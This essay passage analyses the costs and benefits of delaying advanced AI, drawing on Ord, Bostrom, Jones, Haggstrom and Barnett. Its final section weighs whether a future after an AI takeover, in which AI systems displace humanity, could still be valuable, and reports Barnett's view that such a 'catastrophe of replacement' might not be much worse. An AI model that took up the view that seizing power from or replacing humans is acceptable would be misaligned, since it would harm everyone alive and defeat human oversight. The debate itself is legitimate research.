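Whether a delay adds risk depends on whether the danger comes with time or with progress. A country that keeps nuclear weapons on alert runs some risk every year, so taking longer to reach a safer arrangement adds risk. Testing a dangerous new technology may instead carry a risk that people face once, whenever they do it. Postponing the test doesn't add to that risk unless waiting changes how carefully they carry it out. Either way, a pure shift of the curve can't represent the effect, because the chance of reaching the later years has changed.

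### Delays that the world makes up

A delay may not last forever, since developers can recover lost time after a pause.

Ord gives a formula for a temporary speed-up, which we can reverse. Suppose civilisation is d years behind until some date c, and then returns to the original schedule. It still gains d extra years at the present level. What it misses is the slice of the original curve just before c, because it has to jump over that slice to catch up. The loss is about

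(v(c) − v(0)) × d.

If the world makes up a one-year delay when value per year has reached only 3, the loss is 2 units instead of 99. If it catches up before value starts to rise, the loss is zero. If it catches up after value has reached 100, the loss is the full 99, because the whole rise has already happened a year late.

In the temporary case, it no longer matters whether the date civilisation ends is fixed or moves, because both versions of the future are the same by then. This makes the loss easier to estimate. The temporary case may also be more realistic for AI, at least if nothing else permanently depends on when AI arrived.

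A temporary delay can lose more value than a permanent one. Suppose value per year peaks at 150 and later settles at 100. A permanent one-year delay loses 99, but a one-year delay that the world makes up exactly at the peak loses 149. The permanent delay loses less because, while value is falling, a world that is a year behind has more value than it would have had on schedule. Ord makes the corresponding point about speed-ups, which do the most good if they end exactly at the peak.

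### A permanently slower pace

A rate change is different, because the gap keeps growing. Ord writes γ for the factor by which progress speeds up, so that γ = 1.01 means 1% faster and γ = 0.99 means 1% slower. For a small change and a fixed end, the effect on total value is about

(v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ,

where v̄ is the average value per year. With a moving end, it is

−v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ.

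For a slowdown, 1 − 1/γ is negative. A permanently slower pace is therefore bad if the end date is fixed and the end is better than the average. It is good if the end date moves later and the future is good overall, because people then spend longer at every stage.

To use the first formula, we must specify how long the rise takes. Suppose value rises in a straight line from 1 to 100 over the first 1,000 years and then stays there. If progress is 1% slower, the rise takes about ten years longer. Value during the rise is on average 49.5 units a year below its later level, so the loss is about 500 units, or five times the loss from a one-year delay. If the same rise took the whole million years, the loss would be about 495,000 units. With a moving end, the slowdown would instead stretch the whole future by about 1%, adding roughly a million units if value is 100 for most of that future.

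| What happens | Change in total value | Example with the standard numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent delay of d years, fixed end | −(v(τ) − v(0)) × d | −99 |
| Permanent delay of d years, moving end | +v(0) × d | +1 |
| Delay that the world makes up at date c | −(v(c) − v(0)) × d | −2 if it catches up when yearly value is 3 |
| Permanently slower pace, fixed end | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | About −500 if 1% slower with a 1,000-year rise |
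| Permanently slower pace, moving end | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | About +1 million if 1% slower |

A delay to AI would set later progress back by a fixed amount of time rather than slow it permanently, even if AI speeds up everything else, as many people expect. Suppose AI makes all progress ten times as fast once it arrives, but it arrives a year late. During that year, the world makes one year of progress at the old pace, which would have taken about five weeks with AI. From then on, civilisation reaches every stage about 0.9 years late. This gap doesn't grow, because progress is equally fast in both cases once AI has arrived.

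Ord makes a similar point about deliberate attempts to raise the rate of progress. If the rate would have risen anyway, raising it now only makes the rise happen sooner. A delay to AI permanently lowers the rate only if it prevents some later acceleration from ever happening. If the slowdown is temporary, civilisation just falls behind. For example, a safety measure that makes all progress 1% slower for 50 years leaves it half a year behind.

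### A lasting difference that is barely contingent

We can also write Ord's result as significance × persistence × contingency, the formula MacAskill and colleagues use. For simplicity, we treat the rise from 1 to 100 as a single step at the start. The state of affairs is "civilisation has reached the higher level", and the event is reaching it on time instead of a year late.

- Significance is 99 units a year, the difference between the higher level and the present one.
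- Persistence is 1,000,000 years.
- Contingency is 1 / 1,000,000, because civilisation would have been at the higher level for 999,999 of those years anyway.

The product is 99 × 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 99, as before.

As with the water filter invented ten years early, a longer future raises persistence but lowers contingency by the same factor, so their product doesn't change.

A permanent one-year delay changes the total time civilisation spends at the higher level by only one year. The delay can look like a very persistent effect because civilisation is still a year behind schedule after a million years, but being behind schedule has no value or disvalue in itself.

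If the delay also postpones the end of civilisation by a year, the higher level lasts equally long with or without the delay, so its contingency is zero. Civilisation lasts 1,000,001 years instead of 1,000,000. The extra year is worth 1 unit, and the formula gives 1 × 1,000,001 × 1/1,000,001 = 1.

### A hundred trillion lives per second

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* measures the loss from delay in lives. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars with room for ten billion people around each. That would make 10²³ people alive at once. Bostrom concludes that every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) potential human lives. (Dividing 10²³ by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10¹³, so the published figure is rounded up.) Bostrom estimates that if minds could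 run on computers, a century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives.

The loss from each second of delay is large, but so is the value of the whole future, because a civilisation that could support so many lives each second could go on doing so for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

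The same reasoning gives a smaller figure for the shorter future used here. One percentage point of 100 million units is 1 million units, which equals the loss from about 10,000 years of delay at 99 units a year. In both cases, a percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of about a hundredth of the future's length.

Bostrom treats value as a *flow*, in which any starlight that nobody collects this year is lost. But much of the value might come from a *stock* of resources that would still be there a year later. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as light, if anyone can build the machinery. A civilisation that could do this would lose little by arriving after some of the stars had burned for longer.

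Waiting might even bring a gain, because the universe is cooling and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a piece of information falls with temperature. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could support up to a trillion times as much computation, although other limits on hardware might apply long before that. If most value came from such computation, a year's delay now would lose only the resources that decayed or moved out of reach in the meantime, and the figure of 99 would be too high.

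### Galaxies that move out of reach

Some resources move out of reach over time because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything we send, even light, to catch them. Ord calls the region we can still affect the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places its edge at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which matches Ord's radius.

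About three galaxies leave this region every year. In absolute terms this is a staggering loss, thousands of stars every second, but it reduces the volume of the region by only about one part in five billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste". Ord's later calculations show how slowly the losses build up:

| Delay in setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
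|---|---|
| 1 million years | About 0.02% |
| 10 million years | About 0.2% |
| 100 million years | About 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% |
| 10 billion years | About 80% |

Slower spacecraft can reach far fewer galaxies, but each year of delay puts about the same share of them out of reach at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. Ord concludes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of a successful departure or the quality of what people did on arrival by one part in five billion.

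Strictly speaking, this loss is a trajectory change rather than part of the timing loss as defined here, because galaxies that move out of reach stay out of reach, which makes the future slightly smaller. Unlike the 99-unit timing loss, it grows with the total value at stake. In a future worth 100 million units, one part in five billion is only 0.02 units, and a civilisation that lasted a million years couldn't reach most of those galaxies anyway. But if civilisation spread that far and lasted 50 billion years at an average of 100 units a year, the galaxies lost in one year would be worth about 1,000 units, which is ten times the timing loss but still a minute fraction of the whole.

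This loss applies in full only if delaying AI by a year also delays the departure of the spacecraft by a year. The figures also assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that other models remain possible. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies we could eventually reach. If it accelerated much faster, it could tear galaxies and even atoms apart at a finite date, and that fixed end would be a reason to be less patient.

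### When the timing loss is a large share of the future

The loss is a small share of the future because value spends a very long time near its final level. If value keeps growing exponentially until the end, that is no longer true. Suppose it grows at a rate g per year. The area under an exponential curve is

V = (v(τ) − v(0)) / g,

so with a fixed end the loss from a delay of d years is

(v(τ) − v(0)) × d = g × d × V.

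At 2% annual growth, a one-year delay makes each later year about 2% worse than it would have been, which reduces the total value of the future by about 2%, however long the future is.

Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long, and the arithmetic supports this. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ord suggests that growth might instead be cubic in the long run, because a civilisation spreading outwards in all directions reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. A one-year delay then loses about 4 / τ of the future's value, or four millionths over a million years. So the loss can be small even if value is still rising at the end, as long as it isn't rising by a substantial percentage each year.

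The share lost is also larger if the future is short. If civilisation will last only 100 years at 100 units a year, a one-year delay with a fixed end still loses 99 units, but this is about 1% of the total. Someone confident that humanity will die out within a century or two, whatever we do about AI, should therefore take the timing loss much more seriously than someone who expects a million years.

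Discounting has a similar effect even if the future is long. Suppose value rises to 100 at once, and a government counts each year's wellbeing as 1% less important than the previous year's simply because it comes later. The million-year future is then worth only about 10,000 units, and a one-year delay costs about 99 of them, or 1%. It no longer matters whether the end is fixed or moving, because anything a million years away has almost no weight.

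Many economic analyses discount in this way, and Ord thinks this is another reason the question of how humanity ends has received so little attention. In the Forethought essay, he objects that if faster progress is good only on this basis, the case for it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Someone who accepts a 1% discount rate can reasonably regard a year's delay as a large loss, but they would also place very little value on a permanent improvement to the far future.

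## Counting what people alive today would lose

In the standard example, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of the value of the whole future, but some people would lose everything they stood to gain. Suppose AI leads to a cure for most diseases of old age in 2036 instead of 2035. Someone who is 50 in 2035 would get the cure at 51 and lose a year of better health, while someone who is 85 and dies before the cure arrives would never benefit from it.

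The area under the curve hardly changes when the 85-year-old dies, because people born later can make up the missing years. On a person-affecting view, other people's lives don't make up for that loss. If only people alive today count, the calculation excludes nearly all of the million-year future, and lost time becomes the main harm of a delay. The main benefit is a lower chance that AI kills those people.

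### Sixty million deaths a year

INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations data from France's national demographic institute, gives a world population of 8.30 billion and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or about 64 million deaths annually. Statistics Times' *world death and birth rate* (2025), also based on UN figures, gives 63.14 million deaths for 2025, or nearly 173,000 a day. Roughly 60 million of 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year.

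Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths if it went well, and would kill everyone if it went badly. A one-year delay then costs 60 million lives. Each percentage point of risk costs 80 million lives on average, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. In general,

break-even fall in risk = f × D / N,

where D is the number of deaths during the delay, N is the number of people alive, and f is the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the break-even fall is 0.075 points. (Strictly, one should also multiply by the chance that the launch would have gone well, since a catastrophe would have killed the same people anyway. At a 20% risk, this lowers 0.75 to about 0.6.)

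This count treats all deaths as equal, which makes sense only if AI would give everyone a very long life. Suppose AI gave each person ten extra years. Someone who dies during the delay misses those ten years, but the average victim of a catastrophe loses about 50: the 40 they could already expect plus the ten extra. The break-even fall in risk is then only 0.15 points, even if AI would have saved everyone who died during the delay. This difference in years lost may matter more as populations age. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

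Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that during a ten-year delay "nearly a billion" people whom AI might have saved would die of disease and ageing. UN figures give a lower total. Ten years of deaths at the 2025 rate come to about 630 million, or about 665 million if the yearly total keeps rising by about 750,000, as it did between 2024 and 2025. Both totals include deaths from accidents, murders and wars. Even with the yearly total rising, deaths would take nearly 15 years to reach a billion.

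The correction doesn't overturn Barnett's main judgements. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The first trade saves about 830 million lives on average and costs at most 63 million. The second saves 83 million and costs up to 665 million. But the second becomes worthwhile if AI would have prevented fewer than about one in eight of the deaths. (Barnett also doubts that a delay would lower the risk much at all, which is a separate question.)

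### How much medicine depends on advanced AI

The share of deaths that a delay would actually cause is therefore crucial, but unknown. One reader suggested to Barnett that developers could speed up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the general-purpose models that cause most of the worry. If those tools can deliver most of the medical gains, delaying advanced AI would cause few deaths.

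Barnett replied that medicine needs far more than discoveries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners depend on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. Barnett expects general-purpose AI agents to help medicine much more than better medical software alone, and thinks that same usefulness makes them dangerous.

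That seems a good reason to doubt that specialised tools will be enough. It is also a reason to expect medical gains to come slowly even after advanced AI arrives, since people will still have to run trials and build factories. But slow gains don't by themselves reduce the loss from a delay. If treatments take ten years to reach patients after AI arrives, a one-year delay moves them from year ten to year eleven, and people who die during that extra year miss them. The loss shrinks only if people use the extra time to remove the obstacles, or find some of the treatments without advanced AI.

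### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He argues that comparing it to Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today is going to die anyway.

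The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

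(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This startling figure depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy drops to 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 66.7%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

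where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The model also assumes that the benefits start immediately and reach everybody.

Taking a risk below the threshold would raise average life expectancy, but that doesn't mean people should take it. Bostrom notes that x, the probability that everyone dies, can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as certain death for 97% of people and very long lives for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second. Average life expectancy evidently leaves out a lot that people care about, including fairness and whether anyone survives.

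### Waiting for the risk to fall

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when safety research has made the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

Let p be the current risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The best time to launch comes when

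m₀ × (1 − p) = r × p + m₁.

The left side is the cost of waiting a little longer, which is the chance of dying first multiplied by the chance that a launch now would have succeeded. On the right, r × p is the gain in safety, and m₁ is a small allowance for the time people live through while they wait. Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Some of the resulting waits are:

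| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly, but still fast enough to be worth the deaths that occur during the wait. When the research is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and when it is very fast, a short wait gives them most of the benefit.

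But the model probably overstates the harm of short waits. A constant 2.5% annual chance of dying gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, applying the same rule with actual death rates, and accounting for the aging of today's population, raises the best wait from eight months to about ten years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 7%. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on average lifespans.

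### Discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first, a discount rate of 3% a year, favours waiting because the centuries people hope to gain lie mostly in the distant future, whereas a catastrophe at launch would also take away their near future.

A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point, because it increases both what people lose by waiting and what they lose if the launch kills them. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. If life after the launch is much better than life today, discounting itself can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

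The third complication is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses research in health economics to model this, making the value of x years proportional to x^0.74. In the launch-or-never model, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the threshold would fall only from 97% to about 93%. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of no more than 50%.

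The table shows what happens as Bostrom adds these complications one after another, if the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate added | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
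| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even in the last model, which includes all three complications, people launch with a lot of risk remaining. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 50%, they wait 8.4 years and launch when it is 20.6%. If it falls by only 1% a year from the same starting point, they wait 4.4 years and launch when it is 47.9%.

### Who gains from hurrying

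People of different ages have conflicting interests, which these averages obscure. In the model that counts only years of life, a healthy 20-year-old has no reason to accept any extra risk this year, because their chance of dying is already as low as Bostrom assumes superintelligence would make it. If the risk from launching is falling by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would do best to launch at any risk below about 48%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain.

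Many people hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for better odds. The younger populations of poor countries don't count against this, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

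The best launch date could change if it is the young who are badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer than that adds little. On this view, the best launch date is much later, because the old have already had most of what matters and a catastrophe would deprive the young of it.

Bostrom rejects this view. He suggests that people undervalue life after 70 because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to have excellent health for the rest of it. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that the thousandth year of a life would be worth as much as the seventieth, and the largest gains in the model come from years that late in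 a life.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

The calculations so far assume that safety research progresses at the same rate whether or not anyone has built the AI system. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a deployable system, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI is ready, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for one year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that.

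The best pause once AGI is ready is 9.4 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. These results account for the discount rate, the better quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years.

If people can also speed up the first stage, the best choice in the model is to rush through it. With a risk of 20% today, Bostrom finds it best to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At the assumed rates, the risk at launch would be about 10.5%, compared with 9.4% if AGI took the full five years, but the launch would come about four and a half years sooner.

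The case for pausing late seems stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand. Researchers plausibly learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors, even if the 70% figure is a guess. But the argument for hurrying also assumes that a rushed project starts out no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing raised the risk at launch by even a few percentage points, much of the gain would disappear. Developers also have to be able to stop once the system is finished. A developer with the four-month lead assumed earlier could complete the most productive part of the pause alone, but would need its rivals' cooperation for the rest.

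Safety tests can make the pause more useful. In Bostrom's model, more dangerous systems are more likely to fail the tests, so developers launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. In the five-year scenario, if developers are initially unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results make developers confident enough to launch.

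Better medicine would also mean fewer deaths during a pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI was ready but before anyone deployed it, the best pause in the five-year scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, assuming a risk of 50% today. Bostrom thinks such a rapid fall is unlikely, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach patients around the world. The same obstacles would presumably remain for a while after a successful launch, although in the models death rates fall at once.

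### Paying with money instead of time

People could also reduce the risk by spending money instead of delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much they should spend, again without counting future generations. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly income per head of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

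Jones then estimates how much to spend if money can remove only part of the risk. In the main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%, but it is zero in about a third of them, mainly because the risk is very low or the spending achieves little.

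These percentages seem too high, even using Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the main example, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of income, which would make the spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is. The simpler figure of $100,000 per percentage point doesn't have this problem.

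Spending on safety doesn't hold back medicine, since AI can still arrive on schedule. A delay means lost lives as well as lost income. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay lowers each person's chance of survival by 0.75 percentage points, a loss worth $75,000 at the same value of life. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the loss is worth $7,500. A safety programme that cost $20,000 a person and lowered the risk as much as the delay would therefore be much cheaper than the delay in the first case and more expensive in the second. Some safety work, such as watching how a system behaves over several months, also takes time regardless of funding.

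In earlier work on whether to develop AI at all, Jones found that even people concerned only with the living should accept fairly large risks if AI would also lower death rates, which agrees with Bostrom. The question of how much to spend on making AI safer has a different answer because people can pay for safety without giving up AI's benefits.

### Consent and the survival of humanity

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. A surgeon asks the patient before a risky operation, but a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. People who die during a delay never agreed to it either, but most of us think exposing someone to a deadly risk is worse than failing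 to bring them a cure sooner, a difference that a calculation of life expectancy leaves out.

Haggstrom also doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the models, and expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess rather than a survey result, but Bostrom doesn't show that people would accept the risks in the tables either.

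People also care about others. An old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for the grandparent's. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true within families alive today, but no similar concern offsets people's care for descendants who don't exist yet, or their wish for humanity to continue after their own deaths.

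A longer delay makes it harder to ignore people who aren't born yet. According to Statistics Times, about 132 million babies are born each year, so about 1.3 billion would be born during a ten-year delay. If only people already alive matter, these children's interests wouldn't count when the delay began but would count by the time it ended. Most of them would be young enough to prefer waiting longer.

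Bostrom presents the interests of existing people as one of several perspectives, and says that judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival makes delay easier to justify. If extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If extinction is twice as bad as that, the break-even reduction is about 0.38 points, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 0.0075 points.

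## Significance: how much value separates the possible futures

People who think extinction would be a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone alive today usually have in mind the valuable future that would be lost. The size of that loss depends on what would happen instead, which is a question of significance. If the futures that a delay makes more or less likely are equally good, changing their odds achieves nothing, however long they last.

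### The gap between two futures

The usual comparison is between a flourishing civilisation and an empty world. With the standard numbers, the difference is 100 units a year. AI complicates this because systems that displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, which could have some value.

Let G be the value per year of the good future and W the value per year of the worse one, with an empty world at zero. The gap between them is

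s = (G − W) / G,

or the fraction of the good future's benefit that is missing from the worse one. Significance is then s × G. If the good future is worth 100 units a year, some possible gaps are:

| Gap s | Value of the worse future per year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −50 | The worse future is worse than an empty world |
| 1 | 0 | The worse future has no value |
| 0.25 | 75 | The worse future keeps three-quarters of the benefit |
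| 0 | 100 | The two futures are equally good |
| −0.5 | 150 | The supposedly worse future is actually better |

The smaller the gap in value between the better and worse futures, the more a delay has to improve the odds of the better one to make up for the lost time. If the gap is negative, the supposedly "worse" future is actually the better one, and a delay that makes it less likely does long-run harm.

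The gap describes only what happens after an AI takeover, so a gap of zero wouldn't make the takeover harmless. If the takeover killed eight billion people, their deaths would still count, as they did in the calculations for people alive today.

### An asteroid and an AI takeover

Bostrom argues for putting safety before speed on the grounds that extinction would destroy nearly all future value. In January 2026, Barnett objected that this reasoning fits an asteroid much better than AI. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone and prevent complex life from evolving again, so nobody from Earth would ever settle the galaxy. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably still exist and could settle the galaxy themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for everyone alive, but it wouldn't obviously leave the universe without the future lives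 that Bostrom counts.

That argument therefore supports delaying AI only if we also assume that a civilisation run by AI systems would be much less valuable than one run by humans.

People who value the human species for its own sake already accept this premise. For them, s is close to 1 even if the AI systems live wonderful lives. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett calls this view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as a prejudice in favour of one species. Barnett also objects that it would allow us to delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, and so let billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett argues that everyone alive today will be replaced anyway, by later generations of humans or by AI.

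The comparison with later generations is incomplete, because people bring up their successors and pass on many of their values. But Barnett is right that the astronomical waste argument needs the extra premise. A total utilitarian, who counts wellbeing equally wherever it occurs, can't just assume that human wellbeing is worth more.

### Whether AI successors would be conscious

One argument for the premise is that AI systems would feel nothing. Bostrom, whom Barnett quotes, calls such a future "a Disneyland without children", a world full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them. If only conscious experience matters, that world is worth nothing and s = 1.

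Barnett thinks this objection wrongly assumes that biological brains have some special quality that computers can't reproduce. In the 2024 post, Barnett argues that consciousness probably isn't rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

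The octopus is weak evidence about computers, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems made of living cells. A reader of the post added that consciousness may not be part of what makes a mind good at achieving goals, in which case developers could build very capable systems without it. But some utilitarians care about satisfying preferences rather than experience, and might value an AI civilisation even if it wasn't conscious.

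Barnett also argues that a future under human control would probably depend on AI workers too. Whether those workers were conscious would mostly depend on which kind of system was cheaper to run, and that would be much the same whoever was in charge. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore lower the value of both futures. Suppose humans would contribute 20 of the human-run future's 100 units a year and AI workers the other 80. If AI systems can't be conscious, the human-run future is worth 20 units a year and the AI-run future is worth nothing. The gap s is still 1, but it now represents 20 units a year instead of 100.

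### Whether they would pursue anything worthwhile

AI successors might be conscious but spend the universe's resources on things of little worth. Barnett quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks comparing AI systems to companies is as realistic as comparing them to children. Christiano can imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit, just as optimists imagine our successors making strange new kinds of art.

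Barnett replies that a goal can be arbitrary and still bring satisfaction to whoever achieves it. A person can enjoy owning a luxury watch, and an AI system might enjoy making paperclips. Barnett also expects systems trained largely on human writing to absorb human ideas about what is valuable, so their goals are unlikely to be as random as making paperclips.

Barnett also doubts that humans set a high standard for creating wellbeing. Few people are total utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Many want to preserve wild land, even if data centres built there could support immense numbers of conscious minds. AI systems without that preference might create more wellbeing than humans would, which would make s negative.

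*Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, responds to the suspicion that people who fear AI takeover value only human things. Its author would welcome a future full of strange, non-human lives, but expects AI systems to leave a bleak universe with no "fun or wonder of any sort". On this view, s is close to 1 because AI successors would do badly even by a very open-minded standard.

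Barnett's point about human selfishness is also weaker than it looks, because a small minority could create most of the value. Suppose people spend 99% of their resources on ordinary consumption and 1% on something a thousand times as valuable per unit of resources. If an AI-run future with the same resources and only ordinary consumption is worth 1, the human-run future is worth about 11, so s is about 0.91. But AI systems that had learned from human writing might include a similar minority, which would close the gap. So s depends on whether any AI successors would deliberately try to do good and have the resources to do it, which is very hard to predict.

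Another of Barnett's readers suggested that humans should stay in control to keep their options open. If AI systems turn out to be conscious and to have good values, people could still let them spread through the universe later. Barnett replied that this gives human values a special status for no good reason. Keeping the option seems worth something even to a total utilitarian, but only to the extent that people would use it well.

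### Whether they would create suffering

An AI civilisation could also be worse than an empty world. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that fear and stress might be useful in an intelligent worker. If so, an economy of AI workers could contain a great deal of both. If such a future were worth −50 units a year, s would be 1.5, and preventing it would matter more than preventing an empty world.

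However, humans also cause suffering on a huge scale. MacAskill (2025) says in *Better Futures* that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. People might one day own digital minds and treat them like any other software. Suffering therefore widens the gap only if AI successors would cause more of it than humans would. If someone expects a human-run future to be bad overall, G is no longer positive, so they can't use s and should compare the two values directly.

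### Whose values set the standard

Some critics reply to Barnett that humans can judge a future only by values that humans endorse. They argue that AI systems that seize power probably won't share those values, so we should expect them to make the future worse by that standard.

Barnett answers that this argument assumes what is in dispute. If "human values" means whatever leads to human control, an AI-run future scores badly by definition. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds.

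Both sides are partly right. Any standard we use will be one that some humans accept, including Barnett's utilitarianism. But a standard that humans accept can still rank an AI civilisation highly, just as a judge can prefer another country's food. Anyone who claims that AI successors would rank poorly needs a separate argument.

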